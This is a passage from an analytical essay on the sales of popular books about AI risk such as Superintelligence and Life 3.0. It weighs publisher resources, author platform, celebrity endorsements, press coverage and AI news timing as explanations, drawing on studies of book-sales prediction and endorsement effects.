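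A bigger first printing might therefore have put *Superintelligence* on the weekly list. It would probably have made less difference to total sales by 2020, since a reader who couldn't get a copy in September could buy one in November, or buy the ebook immediately. Reach may matter much more for a book's rank in its first month than for its sales over six years.

The shortage also shows that demand for the book in those first weeks didn't come from piles of copies on the front tables of shops.

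### What the authors brought with them

Earlier books, a university post, an organisation the author runs and an existing following all contribute to an author's platform. Platform is different from expertise, which most book buyers cannot judge.

The table shows where six of the authors stood just before publication.

| Author | Occupation | Earlier books | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Physics professor at MIT | *Our Mathematical Universe*, for general readers | Future of Life Institute (co-founder and president) |
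| Russell | Computer science professor at Berkeley | The standard AI textbook, with Peter Norvig | Center for Human-Compatible AI (founder) |
| Bostrom | Philosophy professor at Oxford | Academic books | Future of Humanity Institute (founder and director) |
| Barrat | Documentary film-maker | None known | None |
| Ford | Technology writer, formerly a software entrepreneur | *Rise of the Robots* and another book on automation | None |
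| Chivers | Science journalist | None known | None |

Russell's book was not the bestseller among these, despite his expertise in AI. A generation of computer science students learned the subject from his textbook, which makes him one of the best-known people in the field. But students buy a textbook because a lecturer tells them to, and it doesn't follow that they will buy the author's next book for pleasure. Russell was also much less famous among people who don't study computing.

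Tegmark was a cosmologist writing outside his own field. He had written more than 200 technical papers "on topics from cosmology to artificial intelligence", according to his biography at Porchlight Books, but his reputation as a popular writer came from physics. He had also founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, with his wife and colleagues, according to a Library Journal review on LibraryAware. Through the institute he had worked with Elon Musk on the first grants programme for AI safety research. By 2017 he was writing about a debate in which he had taken part. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer, quoted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, thought that the idea of superintelligence running amok had gained credence "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark".

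Existing readers can account for only part of Tegmark's success with *Life 3.0*, which has more than three times as many Goodreads ratings as his earlier cosmology book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. Even if everyone who rated the earlier book had also rated *Life 3.0*, more than two thirds of the ratings for *Life 3.0* would have come from other people. Some of the people who rated both books probably read *Life 3.0* first.

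Bostrom's platform was narrower and odder. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), he had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and was writing about existential risks by 2001. (Transhumanists want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans.) In 2003 he published his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute.

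Bostrom's simulation argument had some popular appeal and inspired an off-Broadway play in 2012. His institute helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, from which the rationalist forum LessWrong later grew. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into the book's main subject. An early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence* circulated among people at an Oxford conference in January 2011, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom throughout, remembers the institute worrying about too much media attention rather than too little.

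Before publication, Bostrom had a small, committed readership that included people building AI. A few thousand such readers could easily have bought out a cautious first printing, and may have done so. But they can't account for a quarter of a million copies unless they persuaded a great many other people to buy the book.

Barrat had probably reached a far larger audience than Bostrom. His documentaries for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS included *The Gospel of Judas* and *Herod's Lost Tomb*, and his speakers' agency credits his work with record viewing figures. But few viewers remember who directed a television documentary, and people who enjoyed one on Herod's tomb had no particular reason to want a book about AI. An existing audience helps when it knows the author's name and expects the new book to be the kind of thing it likes. Chivers had one advantage, since newspaper readers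 see a journalist's byline, but his book seems to have been his first. His publisher renamed the paperback, which suggests that the original title hadn't done as well as hoped.

### Ford's second audience

Ford's books are the best test of whether an author's earlier success carries over to a later book. *Rise of the Robots* won the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award for 2015, and publishers bill Ford as a New York Times bestselling author, usually without naming the list. When *Architects of Intelligence* came out three years later, many readers of business books already knew him.

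Ford's reputation clearly helped him persuade twenty-three prominent people in AI to give long interviews, which they would hardly have done for an unknown writer. It is less clear that his reputation also attracted book buyers, and there are reasons to doubt it. His earlier book was about losing one's job to a machine, which worries more people than technical disagreements between researchers do. A book of interviews is also harder to sell than a single argument, and Ford had moved from Basic Books, a trade publisher, to Packt.

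If *Architects of Intelligence* sold poorly, any of these could be the reason. Ford returned to Basic Books for *Rule of the Robots* (2021), so the Packt book looks like a side project, and it would be unfair to treat it as proof that he had lost his readers. The case shows that an author with an established audience doesn't always have a powerful publisher. Tegmark had both, so it is impossible to tell from his book alone which one brought it readers.

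### Predicting sales before publication

A dozen books are too few to separate these causes, so a much larger sample is helpful. In *Success in books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) tried to predict how many copies a book would sell in its first year, using only information available before publication.

They took BookScan's 10,000 top sellers for each month from 2008 to 2015, kept the hardcovers, and removed books that didn't represent the general market. That left 170,927 books. They used the books published up to 2014 to work out how well each imprint's and each genre's titles usually sold, then tested their predictions on 9,702 books from 2015.

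For each of those books they recorded three kinds of information:

- **The author:** sales of earlier books, and visits to the author's Wikipedia page as a measure of fame.
- **The book:** genre, topic and month of publication.
- **The publisher:** how well the imprint's earlier books had sold.

The method, called Learning to Place, predicts a new book's sales by comparing it with books whose sales are known. A program is first trained on pairs of these known books to predict which of the two sold more. It then compares the new book with every book in the training set. Each comparison counts as a vote that the new book belongs above or below that title in the ranking, and the prediction is the range of sales with the most votes. The team chose this approach because ordinary statistical methods tend to underestimate the sales of the few books that sell in huge numbers.

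Wang and colleagues scored how well the method ranked books, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For nonfiction, it scored 0.86 and ordinary linear regression scored 0.85. The more elaborate method therefore added little to the ranking, though it was better at predicting how many copies the big sellers sold.

When the predictions used one kind of information at a time, the imprint mattered most for both fiction and nonfiction, with a slightly larger lead in nonfiction. The author's past sales and fame came next. Genre, topic and publication month had only limited influence, though nonfiction published in October sold best.

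This looks like strong support for the publisher explanation, but the researchers had no data on advertising budgets, print runs or tours, so they used an imprint's past sales as a stand-in. They found only that imprints whose earlier books sold well go on publishing books that sell well.

Sales vary enormously within an imprint. At Random House, the best-selling book in the data sold a million copies in a year and the worst-selling sold fewer than a hundred. For many books, the publisher alone was not enough to predict sales well, and the big sellers tended to need a strong author, subject and publisher together.

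One of the model's failed predictions was for *Modern Romance* (2015), the first book by the comedian Aziz Ansari. The model predicted about 23,000 copies, and the book sold 211,000. It came from Penguin Press, the imprint that later published *Possible Minds*. Ansari was no authority on the sociology of dating, but his Wikipedia page had had more than a million views, and an author that well known can sell many copies without expertise in the subject.

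By contrast, *H is for Hawk*, Helen Macdonald's memoir of training a goshawk, sold 140,000 copies when the model had predicted about 3,000. Macdonald had little fame and almost no earlier sales, and the publisher, Grove Press, was good but not among the strongest. *Superintelligence* also had a respectable publisher outside the top group and an author little known to the public.

Misses like these are fairly common. For 14.6% of nonfiction books, the error was more than two standard deviations from the typical one. Wang and colleagues presented this as a sign of good performance, but the share would be about 5% if the errors followed a bell curve. A publisher using the model would be about right on most books but would regularly miss the surprising ones, which are the ones we need to explain here.

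The study also covers only American print hardcovers that had already sold well enough to rank in some month's top 10,000, so it offers little evidence about an ebook from a research institute or a Packt paperback. It stops after one year, and *Superintelligence* sold over many. Still, by the study's measures, Russell's *Human Compatible* had a leading imprint, an author with substantial earlier sales and an October publication date. The data show no obvious reason why Tegmark's book was the one with documented success. Tegmark may have been more famous, and anyone could check this roughly using Wikipedia's page views.

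### Do publishers make bestsellers or choose them?

The main objection to the publisher explanation is that publishers try to buy books that will sell. If they are good at it, their books would sell better than others even without promotion. Wang and colleagues accept this, and attribute the importance of the imprint to both promotion and the publisher's choice of books.

The trial evidence shows that before bidding for a book, an editor draws up a profit and loss statement with a sales forecast based on similar titles and often on advice from the sales staff. That forecast largely determines the advance. The chief executive of Hachette's American company called the relationship between the two "extremely close", and Pan found that publishers' forecasts were reasonably reliable.

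The same process links the author's platform to the publisher. Knopf had already published *Our Mathematical Universe*, so it had Tegmark's sales figures when it decided to publish *Life 3.0*. A well-known author attracts a strong publisher, which then makes the author better known. Because these two possible causes occur together, their effects are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call confounding.

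But publishers can't be choosing purely on promise, because they don't agree on what a book is worth. In one auction that Pan examined, the highest bid in the first round was $300,000 and the winning bid was $1.5 million. The manuscript was the same throughout. Some editors raise their estimates when they see rivals bidding, which is sensible if the rivals know something and expensive if they don't. More than 85% of contracts for books that publishers expected to be top sellers never earn back the advance, according to the government's economist. (Publishers can still make money on these, since they usually begin to profit at about 70% of that point.)

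If publishers spend more on promoting the books they paid most for, two equally promising books can get very different treatment because an extra bidder raised the advance for one of them. Comparing such pairs would be a good way to measure the effect of promotion, but advances and marketing budgets are confidential, and nobody seems to have made the comparison.

Among the AI risk books, *Superintelligence* is the clearest case of a publisher underestimating how well a book would sell. Oxford would not have run short of copies at launch if it had expected anything like 250,000 sales. Therefore, neither Oxford's foresight nor the scale of its promotion can account for most of the book's readership. With *Life 3.0*, Knopf could have recognized a book that would sell well, made it sell well through promotion, or done some of each. If a copy survives, the profit and loss statement that Knopf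 drew up before buying the book would at least show how many readers the firm expected.

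## Famous endorsers and press coverage

Oxford University Press seems to have printed too few copies of *Superintelligence* for its launch. Much of the early demand must therefore have come from something other than the publisher's efforts. The most obvious source is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He recommended the book on Twitter four weeks before its American release, and the press reported his remark.

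A public recommendation from someone famous for other reasons can raise a book's sales in three ways. It makes people aware that the book exists. Readers who trust the endorser's judgement may take it as a sign that the book is good or important. Journalists may also report the endorsement, which tells people who don't follow the endorser about the book.

The awareness an endorsement creates helps most when few people have heard of the book, and the endorser's approval persuades only readers who trust them. News coverage depends largely on how striking the remark is. Musk, for example, recommended two books on the same weekend and made headlines with only one of them.

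### The tweet about nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014. The Financial Times and the Guardian both reviewed it that month, before Musk mentioned it.

Musk tweeted that the book was worth reading and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) dates the tweet 3 August, while Scripps News' *Why Elon Musk Is Comparing Artificial Intelligence To Nukes* places it on Saturday, 2 August. Time zones probably explain the difference.

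Twitter users shared or favourited Musk's tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Within days, ABC News covered it in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), as did The Independent in Britain in *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'*. Both headlines mention Musk and nuclear weapons but not Bostrom or his book, so readers had to open the articles to learn what Musk had been reading.

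Those who did so found the title, and often a short summary of the argument. ABC News also gave the American publication date, 1 September, which was useful free advertising for a book that Americans could not yet buy in shops. Some outlets went further and wrote about the few research centres that study such dangers. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) mentions Tech Times and Business Insider as examples. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, and Bostrom was on its board.)

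Reporters also gave reasons to take Musk's opinion seriously even though he was not an AI researcher. The Christian Science Monitor said such comments "carry weight" when they come from so prominent an inventor. It quoted a Mashable writer's guess that Musk knew about developments in the technology industry that the public had not heard of, and noted that he had invested in an AI company called Vicarious. For readers who accepted these reasons, Musk's comments were evidence that the danger was real as well as a recommendation of the book.

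Oxford had 29 days between Musk's tweet and American publication, and a reprint can take longer than that. The tweet would therefore explain the shortage fairly well, although Bostrom's existing followers could have caused it without the tweet.

The people who visibly responded to the tweet could have bought only a small share of the 250,000 copies sold by the end of 2020. If 5,000 of them had each bought a copy, that would have been 2% of sales. Many more people saw the tweet than responded to it, and still more must have read about it in the news.

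### "Also worth reading"

Musk recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention* that same weekend. The fullest record of what he wrote is Techyes' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is ‘potentially more dangerous than nukes’*, apparently a copy of a report from the technology site The Verge. It reproduces three tweets, all dated 3 August 2014. After the one about Bostrom, Musk wrote that "while on the subject of AI risk", Barrat's book was "also worth reading". He then said he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts up a computer.)

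Two other sources support this account. The CEO Library, a website that collects business leaders' book recommendations, quotes the Barrat tweet in the same words but gives no date. The Christian Science Monitor reported both recommendations in its article about that weekend.

One famous man recommended two books to the same followers, apparently on the same day, and both books gave much the same warning. This is the closest thing to an experiment in this subject.

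| | *Superintelligence* | *Our Final Invention* |
|---|---|---|
| What Musk wrote | Worth reading, and AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | "Also worth reading" |
| Age of the book | One month in Britain, not yet out in America | Ten months in America, no British edition |
| Publisher | Oxford University Press | Thomas Dunne Books, part of Macmillan |
| Later famous endorsers | Bill Gates, in 2015 and 2016 | Musk again, according to publicity for the book |
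| Known sales | Over 250,000 by the end of 2020 | Unknown |

Musk recommended both books to his Twitter followers in nearly the same words. The big difference was that journalists could make a headline from a comparison with nuclear weapons but not from "also worth reading."

The coverage gave Bostrom's book more attention than Barrat's. Pasick opened with the tweets about Bostrom and the boot loader and skipped the one about Barrat that came between them. The Christian Science Monitor gave Barrat's book two sentences, after a longer account of Bostrom's. Barrat got a second mention that October, when Musk said that governments should start regulating AI and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* then mentioned both of Musk's August recommendations.

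But most of the other differences between the books also favoured Bostrom. By August 2014 *Our Final Invention* had been out for ten months. Bookshops had probably returned many of their unsold copies, and the paperback did not appear until February 2015, according to the bookseller Labyrinth Books. Anyone who wanted the book that summer had to order a hardback or download it. *Superintelligence* was about to launch in America, so new copies would reach shops while people still remembered the headlines.

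Barrat's book was even harder to find in Britain. According to *The Bookseller*, Quercus announced the first British edition in 2023 and planned to publish it that July. People who read about Musk's warning in *The Independent* in 2014 could have bought Bostrom's book in a shop, while Barrat's was available only as an import.

Only the difference in publisher should have helped Barrat, at least in America, where Macmillan had far more experience than Oxford in selling to the general public. The Bookseller and the book's Open Road Media page both report that Musk counted *Our Final Invention* among five essential books on the future. Neither gives a date or an occasion, so the claim may only be someone's summary of things he said elsewhere.

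Journalists could introduce Bostrom as an Oxford philosopher who directed a research institute, and Barrat as a documentary filmmaker. These credentials probably made it easier to present their warnings as serious.

The comparison suggests that a recommendation from Musk was not enough to give an AI risk book a mass readership. He recommended *Our Final Invention*, and there is no sign that it became a bestseller. This conclusion would need revising if Macmillan released a large sales figure for the book.

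Comparing the two books does not rule out that Musk's recommendation helped Barrat. A book that sells 50 copies a week could sell ten times as many for a month and add fewer than 2,000 copies to its total. Only the author and publisher would notice the increase. Two books are also too few to show how much of the gap between them came from the nuclear comparison and how much from the publication dates, the missing British edition or the books themselves.

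### What Oprah Winfrey did for novels

The effect of endorsements is hard to measure because famous people tend to recommend books that are already doing well, or that publishers are already promoting. *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements* (Garthwaite, 2014) avoided this problem by studying the book club that the American talk-show host Oprah Winfrey started in 1996. Winfrey picked the books herself, at irregular intervals, and publishers could not influence which ones she chose or when she announced them.

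Garthwaite had weekly BookScan figures for the 25 selections Winfrey made between 2001 and 2010. He compared each book's sales with its own earlier sales, from eight weeks before the announcement to 26 weeks after it. In simplified form, his model is:

ln(weekly sales) = the book's usual level + π(k) + effects of the season and the year + error

The term π(k) measures how far sales differ from their usual level k weeks after the announcement. Because the model uses logarithms, sales are e^π times their usual level. For example, a value of about 4.1 means the book is selling roughly 60 times as many copies as usual.

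Sales did not change unusually in the eight weeks before Winfrey announced a book, which supports the assumption that her choices were unexpected. They peaked in the week after the announcement, at about 6,000% above normal. The effect then faded, but half a year later the books were still selling about 390% more than before. Winfrey's first choice, the debut novel *The Deep End of the Ocean*, had sold around 70,000 copies before she picked it and sold 700,000 more in the following month.

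Among the books Oprah Winfrey chose for her book club, obscure ones gained the most in percentage terms. Over the first eight weeks after the announcement, sales of books near the bottom of the range rose about 12,000%, from roughly 150 copies a week, and sales of those near the top rose 570%, from roughly 3,300. Both reached around 20,000 copies a week. The size of Winfrey's audience seems to have mattered much more than a book's earlier sales.

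Winfrey was exceptionally influential, so Garthwaite also looked at 16 books chosen for a smaller club on NBC's *Today* programme. Their sales jumped too, but the effect was smaller and faded sooner. This evidence is less clear because most of the books were recent and their sales had already risen before the announcement.

Garthwaite found that when Winfrey chose a new book, sales of her earlier choices by other authors rose by about 22%. If Musk's two recommendations in 2014 had a similar effect, the attention to *Superintelligence* would have helped Barrat a little. But Garthwaite also found no sign that people bought more books overall after Winfrey's announcements, so her viewers seem mainly to have switched between books. A person who decided to read one book about AI risk that summer may have bought Bostrom's instead of Barrat's.

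### When a bad review helps

A famous person who recommends a book both makes people aware of it and vouches for it, so the effect on sales alone doesn't show which matters more. Bad reviews help separate the two, because they make readers aware of a book while discouraging them from reading it.

Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, studied 244 hardcover novels that the New York Times had reviewed at full length. They looked for a jump in sales when each review appeared, using BookScan data for up to four weeks before and after it. They used a program to pick out sentences likely to contain an opinion, shuffled them, and scored each one separately. A review counted as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable.

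Good reviews raised sales by between 32% and 52%, depending on how many books the author had already written. Bad reviews cut sales by about 15% for authors with at least ten earlier books, but raised them by 45% for authors with no more than one. Sales of *Fierce People*, by a new novelist, more than quadrupled after a thoroughly hostile review.

These percentages are rough. The standard error for new authors is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a doubling of sales, and the estimate for established authors comes from only 23 books. The difference between the two groups is better supported. Reviews also had a stronger effect around New York City, where more people read the newspaper, as one would expect if the reviews were causing the extra sales. *Is Any Publicity Good Publicity?* (Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2004), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers,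 likewise concluded that reviews mainly inform people about a book, including that it exists.

Berger and colleagues suspected that a bad review could help sell a book because people forget the verdict and remember the title. To test this, they showed 252 people a good or bad review of either a forthcoming John Grisham thriller or an invented book. People who answered straight away were less inclined to buy either book after a bad review. Among those who answered after a long series of unrelated tasks, a bad review still made people less inclined to buy the Grisham thriller but made no difference for the invented book.

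Many commentators attacked Bostrom's and Musk's warnings, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". Most book buyers did not know of Bostrom in 2014, so if Berger and colleagues are right, even hostile articles that named *Superintelligence* may have increased its sales.

### From a book club to one tweet

Musk's tweet was a much smaller event than a Winfrey selection. Her programme had nearly 7.5 million viewers in 2008, she devoted a whole episode to each book, and publishers brought out special "Oprah editions". Many of her viewers regularly bought the books she recommended, while Musk's followers had no such habit and he didn't invite them to read along. Most of Winfrey's choices were novels or memoirs, and only one of the 25 was general nonfiction.

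A brief mention can sell a great deal if enough people trust the speaker. In 2003 Winfrey spent 42 seconds praising smoked turkeys from a small firm in Texas. According to Garthwaite, the firm had been gaining about 5,000 new customers a year, and in the next two weeks it sold 22,000 turkeys to new customers. So the shortness of a tweet isn't a strong reason to think it had no effect, and the size and interests of its audience matter more.

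The 6,000% figure therefore can't be applied to Musk, but some of the pattern probably can. Endorsements raise sales quickly, the effect fades over weeks or months, and little-known books gain proportionately more. This pattern applies to Barrat's book as much as to Bostrom's, so it can't explain why the two fared so differently. News coverage could explain the difference, because it brought Bostrom's title to a far larger audience than Musk's followers.

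Even Winfrey's effect on sales had shrunk to a small fraction of its peak after six months, whereas *Superintelligence* took more than six years to sell its 250,000 copies. Musk's endorsement may well have given the book its start, but something else must have kept it selling.

### Gates, Hawking and Obama

Bill Gates's endorsement may partly explain why *Superintelligence* found a mass readership. He brought up the book on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, a conference in China for politicians and business leaders, according to *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015). Gates was on stage with Elon Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he would "highly recommend" the book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015).

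Gates recommended *Superintelligence* again on 1 June 2016, at a technology conference in America, together with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning. Quartz ran the headline "Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read". Unlike the headlines about Musk, this one was about the books and was aimed at people looking for something to read.

By then *Superintelligence* had been out in Britain for nearly two years. Its best week of sales is unknown, but it made the Times science list in August 2014, so Gates can't have caused that or the shortage at launch. His recommendations came when most books have stopped selling, and may have brought in readers who had missed the first publicity.

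*Life 3.0* had its endorsements before it went on sale. According to Penguin Random House, Musk called it "a compelling guide to the challenges and choices" ahead, and the physicist Stephen Hawking called the discussion of AI's future "the most important conversation of our time". Tegmark's Future of Life Institute used both names to introduce a podcast about the book on publication day, 29 August 2017.

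Musk also tweeted about *Life 3.0* that day, again pairing a recommendation with a line that suited a headline. He called the book worth reading and wrote that AI would be "the best or worst thing ever for humanity", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk warns AI will be 'best or worst thing for humanity'*.

The first appearance of Tegmark's book on the Times list probably reflects sales in the week ending 2 September. That week included publication day, Musk's tweet, several major reviews, and all the advance orders that shops had saved up. Sales fell soon afterwards, as they usually do for a new book with or without a famous supporter. The tweet may have raised the book several places on the list or not at all.

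These endorsements also depended partly on Tegmark's reputation. He had already worked with Musk on grants for AI safety research, and a publisher can use an author's contacts to collect praise for the jacket. An unknown writer with the same manuscript would have struggled to get a quotation from either man. So even if the endorsements sold many copies, part of the credit belongs to the reputation and contacts Tegmark already had.

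Barack Obama included *Life 3.0* in the list of his favourite books of 2018 that he released that December, according to Open Culture's *President Obama Names His Favorite Books, Movies & Songs of 2018* (2018). The book had left the Times list fifteen months earlier, so his recommendation did not put it there. He also gave it no special prominence. The Independent printed it among eleven titles, most of them fiction, and Obama had named many other books earlier in the year.

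Obama may still have brought *Life 3.0* some new readers. His audience was much broader than Musk's and included many people who would never otherwise have picked up a book about AI. Anyone who read it on his advice could have later rated it on Goodreads.

### Coverage before and after the sales

The timing of press coverage matters too. An article that appears before a book sells well may have contributed to its success. A later article can't explain how that success began, and the journalist may have written it because the book was already selling.

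Early coverage of *Superintelligence* consisted of the July reviews, the stories about Musk, and a few more reviews in August. The Economist covered the book on 9 August, and the next day the Telegraph ran a review by Tom Chivers, who later wrote one of the other twelve books. Newspapers often plan reviews weeks ahead, so both pieces may have been unrelated to Musk's tweet.

Bostrom's larger publicity opportunities came in 2015. He gave a TED talk in March and appeared on the BBC interview programme *HARDtalk* on 14 September. On 23 November the New Yorker published a long profile of him, Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). It opens by describing *Superintelligence* as a curious book that had become a Times bestseller the year before, so the book's popularity was part of the reason for the article.

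Khatchadourian also used the endorsements to show that Bostrom mattered. He quoted Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons, mentioned Gates's recommendation, and wrote that Hawking had echoed the book's warning. More than a year after Musk's tweet, journalists were still using it to explain why a difficult book by a philosopher deserved their readers' attention.

By October 2020 the TED talk had 4.8 million views on TED's own site and 2.2 million on YouTube, according to the University of Oxford, or about 28 views for every copy of the book sold. If one view in a hundred had led to a purchase, the talk would account for 70,000 sales, more than a quarter of the total, but nobody knows the real proportion. Some people who watch a talk don't buy the book because they feel they have already heard the argument.

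Barrat's *Our Final Invention* got better press than his low profile today might suggest. The Washington Post, the New Yorker and Science News all praised it, judging by the quotations on the Open Road Media page, and Macmillan quotes praise from Reason and Singularity Hub. Time magazine later listed Barrat among five "very smart people" who thought AI could bring the apocalypse, according to Penguin Random House's *James Barrat*. So favourable coverage in national publications wasn't enough to produce a mass readership either.

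Broadcast coverage doesn't fully explain which books found a mass readership. Shanahan appeared on two of the BBC's best-known news programmes in the same month as Bostrom's *HARDtalk* interview, yet *The Technological Singularity* has no documented mass readership. Bostrom's advantage came more from how long the attention lasted. Potential readers had new chances to notice his book in August 2014, in March, September and November 2015, and in June 2016.

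*Life 3.0* got much of its coverage around its publication date. The Wall Street Journal reviewed it the day before, and Nature ran a review by Stuart Russell two days after. The Guardian's review, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, appeared on 22 September, too late to affect the sales that gave the book its two weeks on the Times list.

Reviews may also have done less to sell books by the end of the period. Sophie Vershbow, who spent about a decade at Simon & Schuster and Penguin Random House, told Marketplace (2024) that traditional media's influence on book sales had fallen greatly during that time, and that celebrity book clubs had partly taken its place. If so, a good newspaper review in 2019 or 2020 would have helped Russell, Ord or Christian less than one in 2013 would have helped Barrat.

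Coverage that follows early success can still matter a great deal for a book that sells over many years. At its average pace of 740 copies a week, *Superintelligence* would have sold about 54,000 copies by the time the New Yorker profile came out, and nearly 200,000 afterwards. Actual sales were surely less even, and more of them may have come early. But the profile, the TED talk and Gates's recommendations all came soon enough to have influenced a large share of the eventual total, though Bostrom might have had none of them without the attention he received in 2014.

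## Timing: AI in the news before and after AlphaGo

News about AI can help every book on the subject, while an endorsement or a review draws attention to only one. One of the biggest AI stories of these years was AlphaGo's Go match in Seoul.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with eighteen international titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. The game has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all, and the methods that beat the world chess champion in 1997 had never produced a Go program to match the best professionals. AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which learn from examples. One network, trained on human games and then on games the program played against itself, suggested promising moves. Another estimated which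 side was winning. The program used both to look ahead along only a few good lines of play.

Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that, if Go programs kept improving at the same rate, one might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did so less than two years later. In the second game it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired, which made a good story even for people who didn't know the rules. DeepMind put the match's worldwide audience at more than 200 million.

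### News that helps a book and news that a book makes

According to the timing explanation, a book sells more copies when its subject is already in the news than it would at a quieter time. Editors running stories about AI need people to interview. For example, Shanahan appeared on the BBC in 2015 during its week of items on intelligent machines. Shops may also order more copies of a book on a subject that customers are asking about.

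Heavy coverage and heavy sales come in the same months whether the news sells a book or the book puts its subject in the news. The order of events helps to separate these explanations. For timing to explain a book's sales, coverage has to rise first, and for reasons unrelated to the book. Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons doesn't qualify, because he was recommending *Superintelligence* in it.

The kind of AI story in the news also matters. An article about driverless cars gives readers little reason to buy a book about human extinction. AlphaGo gave them more reason because, although it endangered nobody, it overtook the best human players sooner than most people expected.

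| Date | AI risk book | Other event | Months from the AlphaGo match |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | *Our Final Invention* | | −29 |
| February 2014 | *Smarter Than Us* | | −25 |
| May–December 2014 | | Public warnings by Hawking, Musk and others | −22 to −15 |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | | −20 |
| January 2015 | | Open letter on AI research | −14 |
| July 2015 | *Surviving AI* | | −8 |
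| August 2015 | *The Technological Singularity* | | −7 |
| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 0 |
| August 2017 | *Life 3.0* | | +17 |
| November 2018 | *Architects of Intelligence* | | +32 |
| February 2019 | *Possible Minds* | | +35 |
| June 2019 | *The AI Does Not Hate You* | | +39 |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | | +43 |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice* | | +48 |
| October 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* | | +55 |
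| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | +80 |

Five of the twelve books came out before the AlphaGo match and seven after it. Each group includes one of the two bestsellers, so the dates alone don't suggest that AlphaGo improved a book's chances of becoming a bestseller.

The warnings of 2014 began two months before *Superintelligence* came out. On 1 May, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek argued in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. Musk's tweet followed in August, and in October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published its open letter the next month. The letter was fairly mild and called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial,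 but Hawking and Musk signed it along with many AI researchers, and journalists often reported it as another warning.

Only the May article could have helped the launch of *Superintelligence* independently of the book itself. The rest of the news came when the book was already on sale, and the book may have prompted some of it, since Musk at least had been reading it. Tegmark's timing is even harder to separate from his reputation. He co-wrote the article and his institute organized the letter, so he had spent three years helping to make the news that may later have sold *Life 3.0*.

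### Counting articles in the New York Times

To know how much ordinary coverage AI received between its famous moments, someone has to count articles, as Fast and Horvitz did in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Fast and Horvitz collected everything the New York Times had published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million articles, and pulled out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", about 8,000 in all. Three online workers rated each paragraph on how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about the future. They also marked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and humans losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz then dropped the paragraphs that had little to do with AI and calculated the share of each year's articles that mentioned the subject.

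That share fell from 1987, at the start of an AI winter (a slump in the field), to its lowest point in 1995. It began to climb steeply in late 2009. By 2016 it was more than four times as high as in 2009, according to Fast's summary of the work on HackerNoon, *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Fast and Horvitz weren't sure of the cause. They pointed out that neural networks had recently begun to do well at tasks such as handling language, and that the newspaper had run a front-page story on a meeting of computer scientists in Asilomar, California, about the long-term future of AI.

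Coverage had therefore been growing for about four years when Barrat's book came out, and for more than six when AlphaGo played Lee. The match can't have started the rise, though it may have sped it up. Barrat wasn't especially early either, at least on AI in general.

The share of AI articles that expressed fears of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its level in the 1980s. "Doomsday" was one of the keywords most closely linked to AI articles between 2010 and 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". But over thirty years the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control, or fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that printed around 100,000 articles annually. There were two to three times as many optimistic AI articles as pessimistic ones.

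The labels are also rough. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses of AI, about one in five of the flagged paragraphs didn't express the worry. Requiring two votes removed the false positives but missed two in five of the genuine cases. But they found a similar rise in the fear of losing control in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, so the trend probably wasn't limited to one newspaper.

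A bigger problem for explaining book sales is that the books may have prompted some of the coverage. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article on what worries "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking", and by then the press had closely tied Musk's worry to Bostrom's book. Using the growth of such articles in 2014 and 2015 to explain why *Superintelligence* sold well is therefore partly circular.

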